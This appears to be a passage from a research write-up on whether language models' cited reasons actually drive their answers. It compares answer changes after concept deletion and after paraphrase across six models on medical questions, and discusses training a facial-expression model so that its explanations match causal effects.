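| Model | Answer changes after deleting a cited concept | Answer changes after a paraphrase | Repeated runs that differ from the most common answer |
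|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% | 9% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% | 27% |

For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, deleting a supposedly important concept changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did. Their deletion scores are therefore weak evidence that any of the cited concepts mattered. The other three models responded more to deletions than to rewording. The comparison is imperfect because rewording alters more of the text, and some reworded questions lost information. For example, one replaced a newborn's small jaw and cleft palate with "distinct facial features".

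Unstable answers may also explain what Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. Deleting a concept cited in support of an answer changed correct answers 21% of the time and incorrect ones 40% of the time. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and then add plausible reasons. But models' answers are probably less stable on questions they get wrong, so any edit would change those answers more often. Instability may also explain why consistent answers had lower deletion scores.

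Deletion also tests whether a concept was necessary for the prediction, which is a stricter condition than whether the model used it. If three symptoms point to the same disease, removing one may leave the diagnosis unchanged even though the model used all three. A doctor's explanation could fail this test for the same reason.

### Deletion and rewriting

Deleting a phrase and rewriting a question can estimate different effects. Suppose a question describes a patient who has just collapsed and has a blood pressure of 88/55. If the reading is deleted, a model could still infer low blood pressure from the collapse. Matton and colleagues also removed information in their medical test, but they told GPT-4o to make the concept's value impossible to determine. A successful rewrite would also have to remove clues like the collapse, which might change other concepts. Replacing the reading with 120/80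 would instead show how the model responds to normal blood pressure.

Deletion takes little compute and doesn't add another model's wording to the question. But it can leave the text incoherent, and it doesn't apply cleanly to a concept the text never states. In an example from Bolla and colleagues, the cited concepts include DiGeorge syndrome, a diagnosis the model inferred from the newborn's symptoms. The case summary doesn't mention the syndrome, so it is unclear what the investigators deleted.

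The two studies also measure the outcome differently. If deleting a symptom lowers the probability of an answer from 0.95 to 0.60, that answer is still the most likely one, so a test that counts only changed answers will usually miss the effect. With two possible answers, the divergence would be 0.56, more than for gender in the nursing example. Repeated sampling with a graded measure is therefore better for both deletions and rewrites.

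If the edit changed nothing else, a large effect from a concept that the model's explanations never mention is evidence against those explanations. It is stronger evidence than finding no effect from a concept they do mention, because that concept may only have been redundant.

### Training explanations to match effects

Developers can also use interventions to train a model whose explanations fit its predictions. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that recognises pain and emotions from facial movements, such as a lowered brow. The model has an internal unit for each movement, and a causal graph specifies which movements should matter for each emotion. Training penalises the model if setting a relevant unit to zero doesn't change the prediction in the right direction, or if setting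 an irrelevant unit to zero changes it.

For pain, agreement between the movements the model relied on and an established pain formula rose from 0.08 to 0.57, while the AUC for detecting pain fell from 0.83 to 0.79. Huynh and colleagues say this agreement measures how well the model follows the graph they supplied, not whether the graph is right. The interventions also act on the model's internal units, so an explanation can match the prediction and still misdescribe the face. When the researchers trained the emotion model with a graph learned from data, its agreement with the movements actually present in the face was 0.24, no better than without the special training. With a graph based on established descriptions of emotional expressions, it was 0.59.
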